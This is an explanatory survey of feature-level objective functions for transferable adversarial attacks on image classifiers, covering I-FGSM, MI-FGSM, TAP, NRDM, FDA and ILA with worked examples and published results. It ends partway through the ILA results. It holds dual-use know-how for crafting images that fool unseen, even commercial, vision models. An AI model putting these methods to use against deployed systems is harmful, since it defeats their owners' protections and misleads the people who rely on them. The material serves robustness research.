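# Feature-Level Objective Functions for Transferable Adversarial Attacks: ILA, FIA, ILPD, BFA and Related Methods

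## What is a transferable adversarial example, and what does the objective function do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the alteration is usually too faint to matter to a human viewer. For example, an altered photograph of a washing machine still looks like a washing machine, but the classifier labels it as something else. A transferable adversarial example also fools models that were not used to create it.

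Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported both effects in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Using small networks that read handwritten digits, they searched for tiny changes that made one network fail, then tested other networks on the altered digits. Digits altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with layers of 100 units. Digits altered to fool the smaller network caused a 6.6% error rate in the larger one. Those rates are low, but random noise of a larger average size caused no errors in either network, so image degradation alone does not explain the shared mistakes. Altered digits also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

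### Who attacks what, and how researchers keep score

In a transfer attack, the attacker has the weights of one network, the surrogate model, and uses it to make an adversarial example meant to fool another network, the victim model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a strict version of this setting, in which the attacker has no access to the victim's weights or gradients and cannot query it while making the example. These restrictions distinguish transfer attacks from white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the victim's weights, and from query-based attacks, in which the attacker sends the victim many inputs and adjusts the example based on its outputs.

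Robustness researchers study this setting because it tests a common and easy defense, withholding a model's weights. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) point out in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* that secrecy stops white-box attacks and that a cap on queries hampers query-based ones. A transfer attack gets past both because the attacker doesn't need the victim model until the adversarial image is finished. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) conclude in *PubDef* that measures such as secret weights are inadequate on their own, and they focus mainly on the threat of an attacker who downloads a public model and uses it as the surrogate.

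Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found similar evidence in a small test on a commercial service. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, they submitted 100 images per attack to Google Cloud Vision without knowing its architecture or training data. Even a plain baseline attack changed the top label on 55 of them. That count probably overstates the attack's success, because the service has its own set of labels and may swap one reasonable label for another.

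Secrecy still gives a model some protection. Across nine attacks and 181 models, Fenaux and colleagues found that attackers did better when the surrogate matched the victim in having, or lacking, a defence against adversarial examples. Most research on these attacks uses ImageNet, a public collection of photographs labelled in 1,000 categories. Against undefended ImageNet models, undefended surrogates lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points more than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended ImageNet models, defended surrogates had the advantage, but by only 1.7 points. An attacker who does not know whether the victim is defended has to guess which kind of surrogate to use. Most experiments also make the attack easier by training surrogate and victim on the same public images, so that they differ only in architecture.

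An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, which is strictly harder. Zhao and colleagues explain that many directions away from the correct label, including some random ones, work for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack has to find the direction of one particular class.

Without a limit on the change, an attacker could paint over the picture. The usual limit is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any of a pixel's three colour values. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept ε at or below 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, because viewers see such changes as slight noise if they notice them at all. Sixteen has since become the common setting for transfer experiments, although Fenaux and colleagues used 4 on ImageNet. Halving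 the budget from 16 to 8 reduced the success rate of Zhao and colleagues' baseline attack on VGG-19, a standard image classifier, from 72.7% to 50.7%.

Those percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of adversarial images that a given model misclassifies. Careful experiments start with images that every tested model labels correctly, so that the victim's ordinary mistakes don't count as successes. Some papers instead report accuracy after the attack, where a lower number means a stronger attack. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define a fooling rate that counts only the examples that already fooled the surrogate. Suppose 60 of 100 examples fool the surrogate, 30 of those 60 also fool the victim, and 5 of the remaining 40 fool only the victim. The attack success rate on the victim is 35%, and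 the fooling rate is 50%. The two measures can differ considerably for an attack that gives up some strength on the surrogate to transfer better.

### One step of the attack, on two pixels

Most attacks of this kind solve, approximately, one optimisation problem. Given an image x with correct label y, and a surrogate f, they look for

x′ = argmax L(f(x′), y), with no pixel of x′ further than ε from x.

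The attack tries to maximize L, the objective function. The default is cross-entropy, the loss used to train classifiers. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Training changes the weights to lower this loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

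Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Kurakin and colleagues broke the move into many small steps. Their iterative version, I-FGSM, is the standard baseline attack:

x′ₜ₊₁ = clip( x′ₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(x′ₜ), y)) ),

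where α is the step size and ∇L, the gradient, lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter.

A toy classifier with two labels receives an image of two grey pixels with values (130, 252). The logit for "cat" is 0.10 times the first pixel, and the logit for "dog" is 0.05 times the second. The logits are therefore 13.0 and 12.6, and the classifier correctly predicts "cat" with probability 0.60 and a loss of 0.51. The budget is 8 and the step size is 4. One step runs as follows.

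1. Gradient: backpropagation gives (−0.040, +0.020). Darkening the first pixel raises the loss, and so does brightening the second.
2. Sign: I-FGSM keeps only the signs, (−1, +1). The first pixel matters twice as much as the second, but both will move by the same amount.
3. Step: four units in those directions give (126, 256).
4. Clip: no pixel can exceed 255, so the result is (126, 255). Both values lie within 8 of where they started.

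The new logits are 12.60 and 12.75, so the classifier now predicts "dog", and the loss has risen to 0.77. A second step takes the first pixel to 122. A third step would take it to 118, but the minimum within the budget is 122, so clipping resets it to 122.

In the toy example, two pixels had to change visibly to tip a nearly even decision. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 150,528 colour values, so much smaller changes can add up to a large shift in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the linear case: if a score depends on n inputs with weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the right direction shifts the score by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs even though the budget ε is fixed. For a linear classifier, the sign step is also the most damaging change the budget permits, ignoring pixel limits. Real networks are nonlinear, so the gradient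 changes as the image changes, and many small steps raise the loss more than one large step.

Curvature also means that the gradient can swing about from one step to the next. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, steadied it by adding a memory of earlier gradients. Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁,  x′ₜ₊₁ = clip( x′ₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) ).

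Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, puts the gradients from every step on the same scale, and μ sets how much of the previous running total to keep. In the two-pixel example, the first scaled gradient is (−0.67, +0.33). If the classifier were curved, the second might be (+0.25, +0.75). I-FGSM would then switch to brightening the first pixel. With μ = 1, the running total is (−0.42, +1.08), so MI-FGSM would keep darkening it.

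### Overfitting to the surrogate

I-FGSM hardly ever fails on its own surrogate. In a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, adversarial examples made on ResNet-50, another standard classifier, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images and VGG-16 on 36.5%. Researchers call this gap overfitting. Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogate as the training data and the victim as the test data. Two networks that classify equally well draw broadly similar boundaries between labels, but each has its own odd pockets where the label flips. A greedy attack will often end in one of the surrogate's pockets, and the victim may not have a pocket in the same place.

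The size of the gap depends on the set-up. Zhao and colleagues' 72.7% on VGG-19 also came from ResNet-50 and essentially the same attack, but with different images and settings, so a single figure for how well I-FGSM transfers means little. The direction of the effect has better support. Dong and colleagues made examples on Inception-v3 and tested them on a victim model, its successor Inception-v4. One full-size FGSM step fooled the victim 28.2% of the time. Ten small I-FGSM steps did much better on the surrogate (100%) but worse on the victim (22.8%). Adding momentum kept the surrogate rate at 100% and raised the victim rate to 48.8%.

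### What an attack designer can change

Momentum changes the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. A designer can instead change the images on which the attack computes its gradients, for instance by randomly resizing and padding them before each step so that the perturbation cannot depend on exact pixel positions. Another option is to change the objective L, which determines what the attack optimises for inside the surrogate. Surveys also list attacks that modify the surrogate itself, combine several surrogates, or train a second network to produce perturbations. A designer can combine these changes freely, and attacks with a new objective commonly still use MI-FGSM's update rule.

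The objective functions of the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA), the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), Intermediate-Level Perturbation Decay (ILPD) and the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA) score a change to the image by its effect on the surrogate's hidden layers, rather than by the output loss alone.

Hidden layers are the stages of computation between the pixels and the logits. Each one computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. In a convolutional network, the result is a stack of grids, one for each pattern the layer has learned to detect. Each number in a grid is called an activation, and it measures how strongly the pattern is present at that place in the image. The feature map is the set of all activations in a chosen layer for a given image. For example, a middle stage of ResNet-50 turns a 224-by-224 photograph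 into 512 grids of 28 by 28, or about 400,000 numbers. Early layers mostly respond to colours and textures, and later ones to larger and more meaningful parts of the scene.

The standard notation, used for instance in the ILPD paper, *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023), cuts the network in two at the chosen layer:

f(x) = g(h(x)).

Here h is everything from the pixels up to that layer, so h(x) is the feature map, and g is the rest of the network, from the feature map to the logits. The chain rule of calculus then shows exactly where the objective enters. For the ordinary output loss, the gradient that I-FGSM needs is

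∇ₓL = Jₕᵀ · ∇ₕL.

The factor on the right, ∇ₕL, has one entry for each activation and gives the direction in which the feature map should move to raise the loss. Computing it takes a backward pass through g. The factor on the left, the transposed Jacobian of h, translates that direction into pixel changes. If L is replaced with an objective D that depends directly on the feature map, the gradient becomes Jₕᵀ · ∇ₕD. This changes the direction in feature space but leaves the translation into pixels, the sign, the step, the clip and the momentum the same.

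The simplest feature objective is half the squared distance between the two feature maps, D = ½‖h(x′) − h(x)‖². Its direction ∇ₕD is the feature perturbation, h(x′) − h(x), so it pushes each activation further the way it has already moved, in proportion to how far it has moved. The formula uses neither the correct label nor g. The attack cannot start from the clean image, because the feature perturbation and the gradient are both zero there. Random noise or a few steps of a baseline attack must supply the first direction.

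## Why attack hidden layers instead of the output?

The output loss depends on every layer of the surrogate, including late layers that may work quite differently in the victim. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018) hypothesize in *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* that networks trained on the same task learn similar low-level features but diverge at some depth, as each builds its own high-level features. If so, damaging features that both networks compute should also disrupt the victim, and the best layer to attack should be the latest one whose features are still general.

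The idea draws on research into reusing trained networks. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) bases its attack on a 2014 finding by Yosinski and colleagues that features transfer between networks trained on similar data and become more class-specific with depth. This finding supports the idea only indirectly, because a feature that still works when copied into a second network may not be one that the second network would have learned by itself.

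Huang and colleagues tested the role of depth on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their attack, ILA, takes an existing adversarial example and enlarges its effect on one chosen layer. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, ILA worked best on the third of the network's four main blocks, where it cut the accuracy of one victim, SENet-18, to 27.4%, compared with 44.4% under plain I-FGSM. ILA's advantage nearly vanished at the fourth block (42.4%), as the hypothesis predicts. But it also nearly vanished at the first block (42.6%), where features should be the most widely shared, so sharing can't be the only factor. Huang and colleagues suggest that the layers after the attacked one dampen the disturbance, so an earlier disturbance passes through more layers and has more chance to fade.

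They also attacked the third block's 256 channels, the grids that make up its feature map, one at a time. Attacks on channels whose activations varied more across the dataset transferred better to GoogLeNet, another victim. Huang and colleagues argue that these channels carry more information, and that other models are more likely to share it. The experiment did not measure whether models share this information, though, and attacks on these channels may transfer better because the channels have more influence on the surrogate's later layers.

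### Matching another image's features

The first attack on hidden layers had a different purpose. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, wanted to know whether a slightly altered image could have almost the same internal representation as a completely different image. They started from a source image x, chose an unrelated guide image x_g, and solved

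x′ = argmin ‖h(x′) − h(x_g)‖², with no pixel of x′ further than ε from x.

Sabour and colleagues tested a feature-matching attack on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, using 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs. In each pair, they altered one image, the source, so that its features at a layer near the output matched those of the other, the guide. The perturbation budget was usually 10. CaffeNet never gave the altered image its source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's, even though the attack's formula contains no labels.

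Part of this success may have little to do with what the network had learned. At that layer, the attack reduced the distance to the guide to about 12% of its starting value, and it did the same after Sabour and colleagues replaced CaffeNet's trained weights with random orthogonal ones. Small pixel changes can evidently move deep features a long way even in an untrained network, so an attack's ability to move features is not evidence that other networks share them. That evidence can only come from testing the attack on a victim network.

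Sabour and colleagues briefly tested their altered images on other networks. On average, these networks misclassified 54% of the images, but they usually did not choose the guide image's label.

Inkawhich and colleagues adapted feature matching for transfer by replacing Sabour's slower optimiser with momentum and sign steps. Their Activation Attack moved the source image's features at one layer towards those of an image from a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, it caused errors on 91.5% of images, and 75.1% of images received the chosen label. For the baseline, a targeted version of MI-FGSM, the figures were 84.1% and 42.5%. On ImageNet, the Activation Attack caused errors on 80.6% of images, against 47.8% for the baseline, but only 2.6% received the chosen label. The ImageNet comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage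 in causing errors, because an attacker who wanted any error would have used the untargeted MI-FGSM.

The best depth varied between surrogates. On CIFAR-10, deep layers worked best in DenseNet-121 and middle layers in VGG-19. In the ImageNet version of DenseNet-121, early and middle layers worked best. For a given CIFAR-10 surrogate, however, success changed with depth in the same way on both victims. An attacker can therefore choose a layer using a stand-in victim. But this result doesn't fit well with the idea of a point where two networks diverge, since that point should depend on both networks.

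### TAP: distance at every layer

An untargeted attack doesn't need a guide image. It can push the features away from where they started, in any direction. In 2018, Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, added this idea to the ordinary output loss. Their method, TAP, maximises

L(f(x′), y) + λ · Σ_d ‖T(h_d(x′)) − T(h_d(x))‖₂ + η · Σ_i |(w ∗ (x′ − x))_i|,

where h_d(x) is the feature map at layer d, and λ and η set the weight of the two added terms.

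The first added term sums the feature distance over the layers. TAP rescales each layer's activations to between 0 and 1 so every layer counts about equally. The function T then takes the square root of each activation's size and keeps its sign, which stops a few large activations from dominating the sum. For two ResNet surrogates, Zhou and colleagues used only selected layers because the networks had too many to include them all.

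Besides improving transfer, Zhou and colleagues used this term because the gradient of the output loss in a deep network can become extremely small by the time backpropagation reaches the pixels. A loss at an intermediate layer backpropagates through fewer layers, so it gives the attack a usable gradient within a few steps. They also expected large changes in the feature maps to produce large changes in the output.

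The last term rewards smooth perturbations. The filter w replaces each value of the perturbation with the average over a 3-by-3 patch. A patch that brightens uniformly by 16 has an average of 16, while one whose pixels alternate between +16 and −16 like a chessboard has an average of less than 2 in magnitude. Zhou and colleagues argue that convolutional layers, which also compute weighted sums over small patches, smooth away this kind of fine-grained noise.

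With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ε at 16, Inception-v4's accuracy was 22.1% after the TAP attack, 67.7% after I-FGSM and 47.3% after MI-FGSM. Inception-ResNet-v2's accuracy was 24.7%, 70.2% and 50.7%, respectively.

Zhou and colleagues claimed that TAP improves white-box strength as well as transfer, but their tables support this only for some surrogates. In the white-box setting, TAP reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 0.0%, compared with 0.01% for I-FGSM. On Inception-ResNet-v2, TAP left 4.8% accuracy, while I-FGSM left 1.2% and MI-FGSM 0.1%. Transfer also depended on the surrogate. From Inception-ResNet-v2 to Inception-v4, TAP and MI-FGSM both left 33.2% accuracy. From VGG-16 to Inception-v4, TAP left 28.1% and I-FGSM left 24.5%. Zhou and colleagues attributed the lack of benefit on VGG-16 to its small number of layers, which means its output gradients are already large.

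TAP adds two terms, one for feature distance and one for smoothness, so the TAP paper also tests each alone, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The feature-distance term greatly lowered the accuracy of every undefended victim except VGG-16, but only slightly lowered that of victims trained to resist adversarial examples. The smoothness term improved the attack on all of the defended victims but slightly weakened transfer to Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. Most of TAP's gain on undefended victims therefore seems to come from the feature-distance term.

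Zhou and colleagues also passed adversarial examples made on Inception-v3 through a victim model, Inception-v4, and plotted the activations of its second-to-last layer with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data to a few dimensions. In the plot, TAP's examples were further from the clean images than those of FGSM or I-FGSM. This tests the hypothesis more directly than a success rate does, but t-SNE distorts distances, and any attack that changes the victim's label must also change its late features.

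### NRDM: distance at one layer

The Neural Representation Distortion Method (NRDM) dispenses with the output loss altogether. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, maximised

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

at a single layer, the third convolution in the third block of VGG-16. Maximising this is equivalent to maximising the simple squared distance, so NRDM too needs random noise to get started.

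The idea came from observing baseline attacks. As I-FGSM took more steps on Inception-v3, the feature distance of its examples shrank, and Inception-v4 classified more of them correctly. MI-FGSM maintained its feature distance and transferred better. Naseer and colleagues inferred that raising the distance directly would improve transfer. The evidence didn't establish this, since momentum could raise feature distance and transfer separately, but the resulting attack, NRDM, worked well. NRDM examples made on VGG-16 with ε = 16 reduced Inception-v4's accuracy to 6.2%, compared with 18.7% for MI-FGSM. NRDM did worse against one defended version of Inception-v3, leaving it with 54.2% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for MI-FGSM.

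An objective that doesn't need labels can also be used to attack systems that don't classify whole images. Naseer and colleagues used VGG-16 to alter street scenes, which reduced the accuracy of SegNet, a network that labels every pixel, from 79.7% to 32.6%. The score of RetinaNet, an object detector, fell from 53.8% to 5.2% on a standard measure of precision. This suggests that networks trained for different tasks also overlap in ways that help attacks transfer, though Naseer and colleagues did not compare NRDM with another attack on either system.

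### FDA: lower the strong activations, raise the weak ones

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) proposed the Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA) to address a weakness in output-loss attacks. They reconstructed images from the deep features of adversarial examples made with PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM, and the results closely resembled reconstructions from the clean images. PGD had changed the label but left much of the image's content intact in the features, which helps explain why such attacks often change the predicted label from one dog breed to another.

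FDA tries to erase that content. At each position in a feature map, it takes the mean activation over all channels of the clean image. It treats activations above the mean as support for the current prediction and those below it as the rest. With h⁺ for the first group and h⁻ for the second, the attack maximises

ln ‖h⁻(x′)‖₂ − ln ‖h⁺(x′)‖₂,

summed over every nonlinear layer in the network. The membership of the groups stays fixed during the attack.

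A feature map with one position and four channels shows how FDA differs from NRDM. The clean activations are (9, 2, 1, 0), and their mean is 3, so only the first channel counts as support. In a photograph of a dog, this channel might detect fur. One perturbation changes the activations to (6, 3, 2, 1) and another to (12, 3, 2, 1). Both are 3.46 from the clean activations, so NRDM scores them equally, even though the second strengthens the evidence for a dog. FDA's objective rises from −1.39 to −0.47 for the first perturbation but only to −1.17 for the second, so maximizing it favors the perturbation that weakens the fur channel.

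Ganeshan and colleagues admit that a high activation does not always support the prediction. If the dog stands on a lawn, a channel that responds to grass may be just as active as the fur channel, and FDA will suppress both, even though the grass channel may not support the prediction.

Most of the FDA experiments measured strength on the surrogate itself, but one came close to a transfer test. It took adversarial examples made on an ordinary Inception-v3 and gave them to a captioning system that started from Inception-v3 and trained it for two million more steps. On CIDEr, a score for how well captions match human ones, clean images scored 103.2. MI-FGSM reduced this to 49.2 and FDA to 4.9, close to the 2.8 for images of pure noise. However, the captioning system started with the surrogate's features, which made it an easier target than a model that learned its features independently.

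### The weakness of plain distance

NRDM and the feature term in TAP reward any change to the surrogate's activations. Some of a layer's activations have a counterpart in the victim, while others exist only in the surrogate. The squared feature distance counts changes in both groups equally, so the attack favors whichever activations are easiest to move. Changes to activations that exist only in the surrogate don't affect the victim. Even among the shared activations, some have little bearing on the label, and the victim's later layers may ignore them.

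Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) introduced FIA in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. They argue that an attack that distorts all features alike can overfit to the surrogate, just as an attack on the output can, because classifiers pick up any signal that improves their accuracy. These signals include faint patterns unrelated to the object in the picture, and the patterns differ from model to model. Wang, Guo and colleagues consider FDA's comparison with the channel mean too crude to prevent this overfitting.

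They compared the attacks on 1,000 images with ε at 16. MIM, their name for MI-FGSM, served as the baseline. These are some of the attack success rates from Wang and colleagues:

| Surrogate → victim | MI-FGSM | NRDM | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 → Inception-v4 | 41.6% | 60.3% | 42.4% |
| Inception-v3 → VGG-16 | 38.6% | 38.5% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-152 → Inception-v4 | 48.2% | 59.1% | 52.3% |
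| VGG-16 → Inception-v4 | 81.1% | 72.8% | 76.7% |

Feature distance clearly helped attacks transfer between the two Inception networks. It made no difference when attacks were transferred from Inception-v3 to VGG-16, whose design is much less similar, and it hurt when VGG-16 was the surrogate. FDA, which has a rule for choosing a direction, did not reliably beat NRDM, which has none.

The comparison may understate how well both older attacks work. Wang and colleagues ran every attack for ten steps and gave the feature attacks a single layer, whereas Ganeshan and colleagues designed FDA for all nonlinear layers. NRDM's original experiments allowed up to 100 steps, and its transfer kept improving with more steps. The difference in steps probably explains much of the gap between the 72.8% here and the result of Naseer and colleagues, who used the same surrogate, layer and budget and left Inception-v4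 correct on only 6.2% of images. The table is therefore better evidence that plain distance is unreliable over few steps than that it is weak in general.

Two later methods, ILA and FIA, address this problem. ILA uses the feature perturbation of an existing adversarial example as a guide and rewards movement in that direction. FIA uses no guide and instead weights each activation by how strongly it supports the correct label.

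## How does ILA make an existing adversarial example transfer better?

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) gave ILA its standard form in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, a revision of the 2018 paper.

### Two runs on the surrogate

The attack goes as follows.

1. Baseline run: an ordinary attack such as I-FGSM runs on the surrogate for ten steps and turns the clean image x into an adversarial example x′.
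2. Guide: the attacker passes both images through the surrogate as far as the chosen layer and subtracts the clean feature map from the other. The difference, v = h(x′) − h(x), is the directional guide. It stays the same from here on.
3. Restart: the attacker sets x′ aside and begins a new image, x″, at the clean image x.
4. Second run: for ten more steps, the attacker changes x″ to raise the dot product of its feature perturbation with the guide, using sign steps and clipping as usual.

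The second run therefore looks for

x″ = argmax (h(x″) − h(x)) · v, with no pixel of x″ further than ε from x.

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. An activation raises the score if it moves in the same direction as it did under the baseline attack, and it gets more weight the further the baseline attack moved it. Huang and colleagues call this objective ILAP, with the P standing for projection, because the score is proportional to how far the feature perturbation extends along the guide.

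For ILAP, the direction in feature space, ∇ₕD, is v. This is nonzero at the clean image, so ILAP, unlike the plain distance objectives, needs no random noise to start. The baseline attack used the correct label and g, the surrogate's later layers, to produce the guide, but neither has any further effect on the second run. I-FGSM recomputes its feature-space direction at every step by backpropagating through g, so its direction changes with g's local nonlinearities.

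The 2018 version continued from x′ instead of restarting from the clean image. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, Huang and colleagues found that it left GoogLeNet with 36.1% accuracy, compared with 35.8% for the later version. The two versions also differ in their loss and step rule, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restarting, but restarting evidently does little harm to the attack.

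### Why features can move further without a more visible change

Huang and colleagues note that a baseline attack's perturbation transfers far better than random noise, so its direction is a useful guide even though it is probably not the best one for transfer. They also note that larger perturbations generally do more damage, whichever layer they are measured in. An attacker should therefore accept a small deviation from the baseline direction in exchange for a larger perturbation. Deviating too far would lose the benefit of that direction, and the result would be little better than noise.

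An attack that has already moved most pixels by the full ε can't make the perturbation much larger in pixel space without exceeding that limit, which would make it easier to see. It can still enlarge the change in the feature maps, because that change depends on the pattern of the pixel changes as well as their size.

For example, suppose a channel computes the first pixel minus the second, plus the third, minus the fourth. The perturbation (+8, +8, −8, −8) changes its activation by 8 − 8 − 8 + 8 = 0, while (+8, −8, +8, −8) changes it by 32. Both perturbations use the same budget because every pixel moves by 8. The second run of ILA searches for the pixel pattern that most affects the activations in the guide.

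### What the dot product rewards

Suppose the chosen layer has only two activations, and the baseline attack raised the first by 3 and the second by 1, so the guide is (3, 1). The baseline example scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. A second run might produce the feature perturbation (4, 1), which scores 12 + 1 = 13, or (5, −2), which scores 15 − 2 = 13.

The two perturbations have equal scores but differ in direction and length. The first points almost exactly along the guide, with a cosine of about 0.997 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The second has a cosine of only about 0.76, but it is longer, at 5.39 compared with 4.12. The score is a dot product, which multiplies the guide's length, the perturbation's length and the cosine, so extra length can make up for a worse direction.

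The difference between the two perturbations is (1, −3), which is at right angles to the guide, since 3 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = 0. Adding any multiple of it leaves the ILAP score unchanged, so ILAP rewards movement along the guide but doesn't penalize sideways movement. Here, (5, −2) lowers the second activation, which the baseline attack had raised. If that activation matters to the victim model, the two perturbations could affect the model differently despite their equal scores. Real feature maps leave far more room for sideways movement, because a map with hundreds of thousands of activations has almost as many independent directions at right angles to the guide. This drift is one of the problems that ILPD addresses by merging the two runs.

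Unlike plain distance, ILAP penalizes movement against the guide. It gives (4, 1) a score of 13 and (−4, −1) a score of −13. The attacker knows that the first direction raised the loss on the surrogate but has no such evidence about the second.

### ILAF: separate terms for size and direction

Huang and colleagues also tried an objective that lets the attacker choose the balance between size and direction. They call it ILAF, with F for flexible. Writing u for the new feature perturbation, h(x″) − h(x), the attack maximises

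α · ‖u‖ / ‖v‖ + (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The first term is the length of the perturbation relative to the guide's length. The second is the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the guide. The coefficient α sets the weight of the first term.

The preprint gives a different formula, almost certainly because of a misprint. It divides the guide in the second term by ‖u‖ instead of ‖v‖, which turns the term into (u · v) / ‖u‖². This would no longer be a cosine. Doubling u without changing its direction would halve the term, so it would penalise size as well as a change of direction. The version in the proceedings of ICCV, a computer vision conference, and the code that Huang and colleagues released, *Intermediate Level Attack* (2019), both use ‖v‖. For the first step, when u is zero and has no direction, the code instead uses the dot product of u with the normalised guide.

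The two-activation example shows the effect of α:

| Feature perturbation | Length | Cosine with guide | ILAP | ILAF, α = 0.5 | ILAF, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), the baseline's own | 3.16 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| (4, 1) | 4.12 | 0.997 | 13 | 1.65 | 4.91 |
| (5, −2) | 5.39 | 0.76 | 13 | 1.61 | 5.87 |

(4, 1) scores higher when α is below about 0.59, and (5, −2) scores higher when α is above that. The 2018 experiments used α values of 3 and 5. At these values, the size term dominates because the cosine term can never contribute more than 1. ILAF can therefore tolerate more sideways movement than ILAP, even though it has a separate term for direction.

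The extra setting, α, improved transfer only slightly. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and the best settings for each attack, ILAF reduced accuracy to 26.3% on SENet-18, 26.6% on DenseNet-121 and 34.7% on GoogLeNet, compared with 27.5%, 27.7% and 35.8% for ILAP. ILAF needed a lot of tuning to gain this advantage of about one point, and the best α differed from model to model, so an attacker who cannot test on the victim could not count on it. Later work mostly uses the dot product.

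### Results on victim models

Huang and colleagues ran the main experiments on CIFAR-10, with ε at 0.015 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 4 on a 0-to-255 scale. They gave the baseline attack and ILAP 20 steps each, and ILAP used 10 for the baseline attack that made the guide and 10 for the second run. ILAP attacked the third of ResNet-18's four blocks, which they had chosen using only the surrogate. Without an attack, each victim classifies about 95% of the images correctly. The table gives accuracy after the baseline attack alone and after ILAP with that attack as its guide, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

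| Baseline attack | SENet-18 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 44.4% → 27.5% | 45.8% → 27.7% | 58.6% → 35.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 33.8% → 30.6% | 35.1% → 30.4% | 45.1% → 37.7% |
| TAP | 31.6% → 28.4% | 32.7% → 28.5% | 41.6% → 36.8% |

Huang and colleagues repeated the I-FGSM comparison with each of the other three networks as the surrogate. ILAP transferred better in all twelve pairings of surrogate and victim, by 11 to 23 points. With MI-FGSM as the baseline, it also transferred better every time, but by only 3 to 10 points.

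ILAP's larger step size, 0.006 compared with 0.002 for I-FGSM, is unlikely to have given it an unfair advantage. In a separate test on 1,600 images, Huang and colleagues raised I-FGSM's step size up to 0.02, and SENet-18's accuracy stayed between 44.9% and 47.2% and GoogLeNet's between 59.3% and 60.0%. In the released settings, ten baseline steps can change a pixel by at most two-thirds of the budget. The guide therefore comes from an unfinished attack, which is enough because the second run uses only the guide's direction.

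MI-FGSM examples transfer much better than I-FGSM examples on their own, but they are worse starting points for ILAP. ILAP reduced SENet-18's accuracy to 30.6% when it started from MI-FGSM and to 27.5% when it started from I-FGSM. An example's transferability is evidently a poor measure of how useful its feature perturbation is as a direction for ILAP.

An attack that barely transfers can still be a good guide. DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary of the surrogate, left GoogLeNet with 89.3% accuracy. ILAP guided by DeepFool reduced that to 50.7%. However, ILAP is designed to use the whole pixel budget, so part of this gain probably comes from making larger changes to the image rather than from targeting features.

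*Intermediate Level Attack* demonstrates the method on an ImageNet photograph of a polar bear. I-FGSM made the surrogate, ResNet-18, classify the image as a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog. One of three victim models, SqueezeNet, made the same mistake, but DenseNet-121 and AlexNet still classified the image correctly. After ILA, all three victims classified it as a large white dog. This single picture was chosen to show the method working, but it illustrates the kind of error that the numbers measure.

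Two ImageNet experiments compared ILAP with TAP and with DI²-FGSM, which randomly resizes and pads the image before each step. Both used 5,000 images, Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and ε = 0.06, or about 15 out of 255. In each experiment, ILAP used the other attack as its baseline, to test whether ten steps of ILAP improve transfer more than ten more steps of the original attack.

| Victim | TAP | TAP, then ILAP | DI²-FGSM | DI²-FGSM, then ILAP |
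|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 21.5% | 16.3% | 50.2% | 26.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 26.0% | 21.7% | 54.6% | 29.3% |

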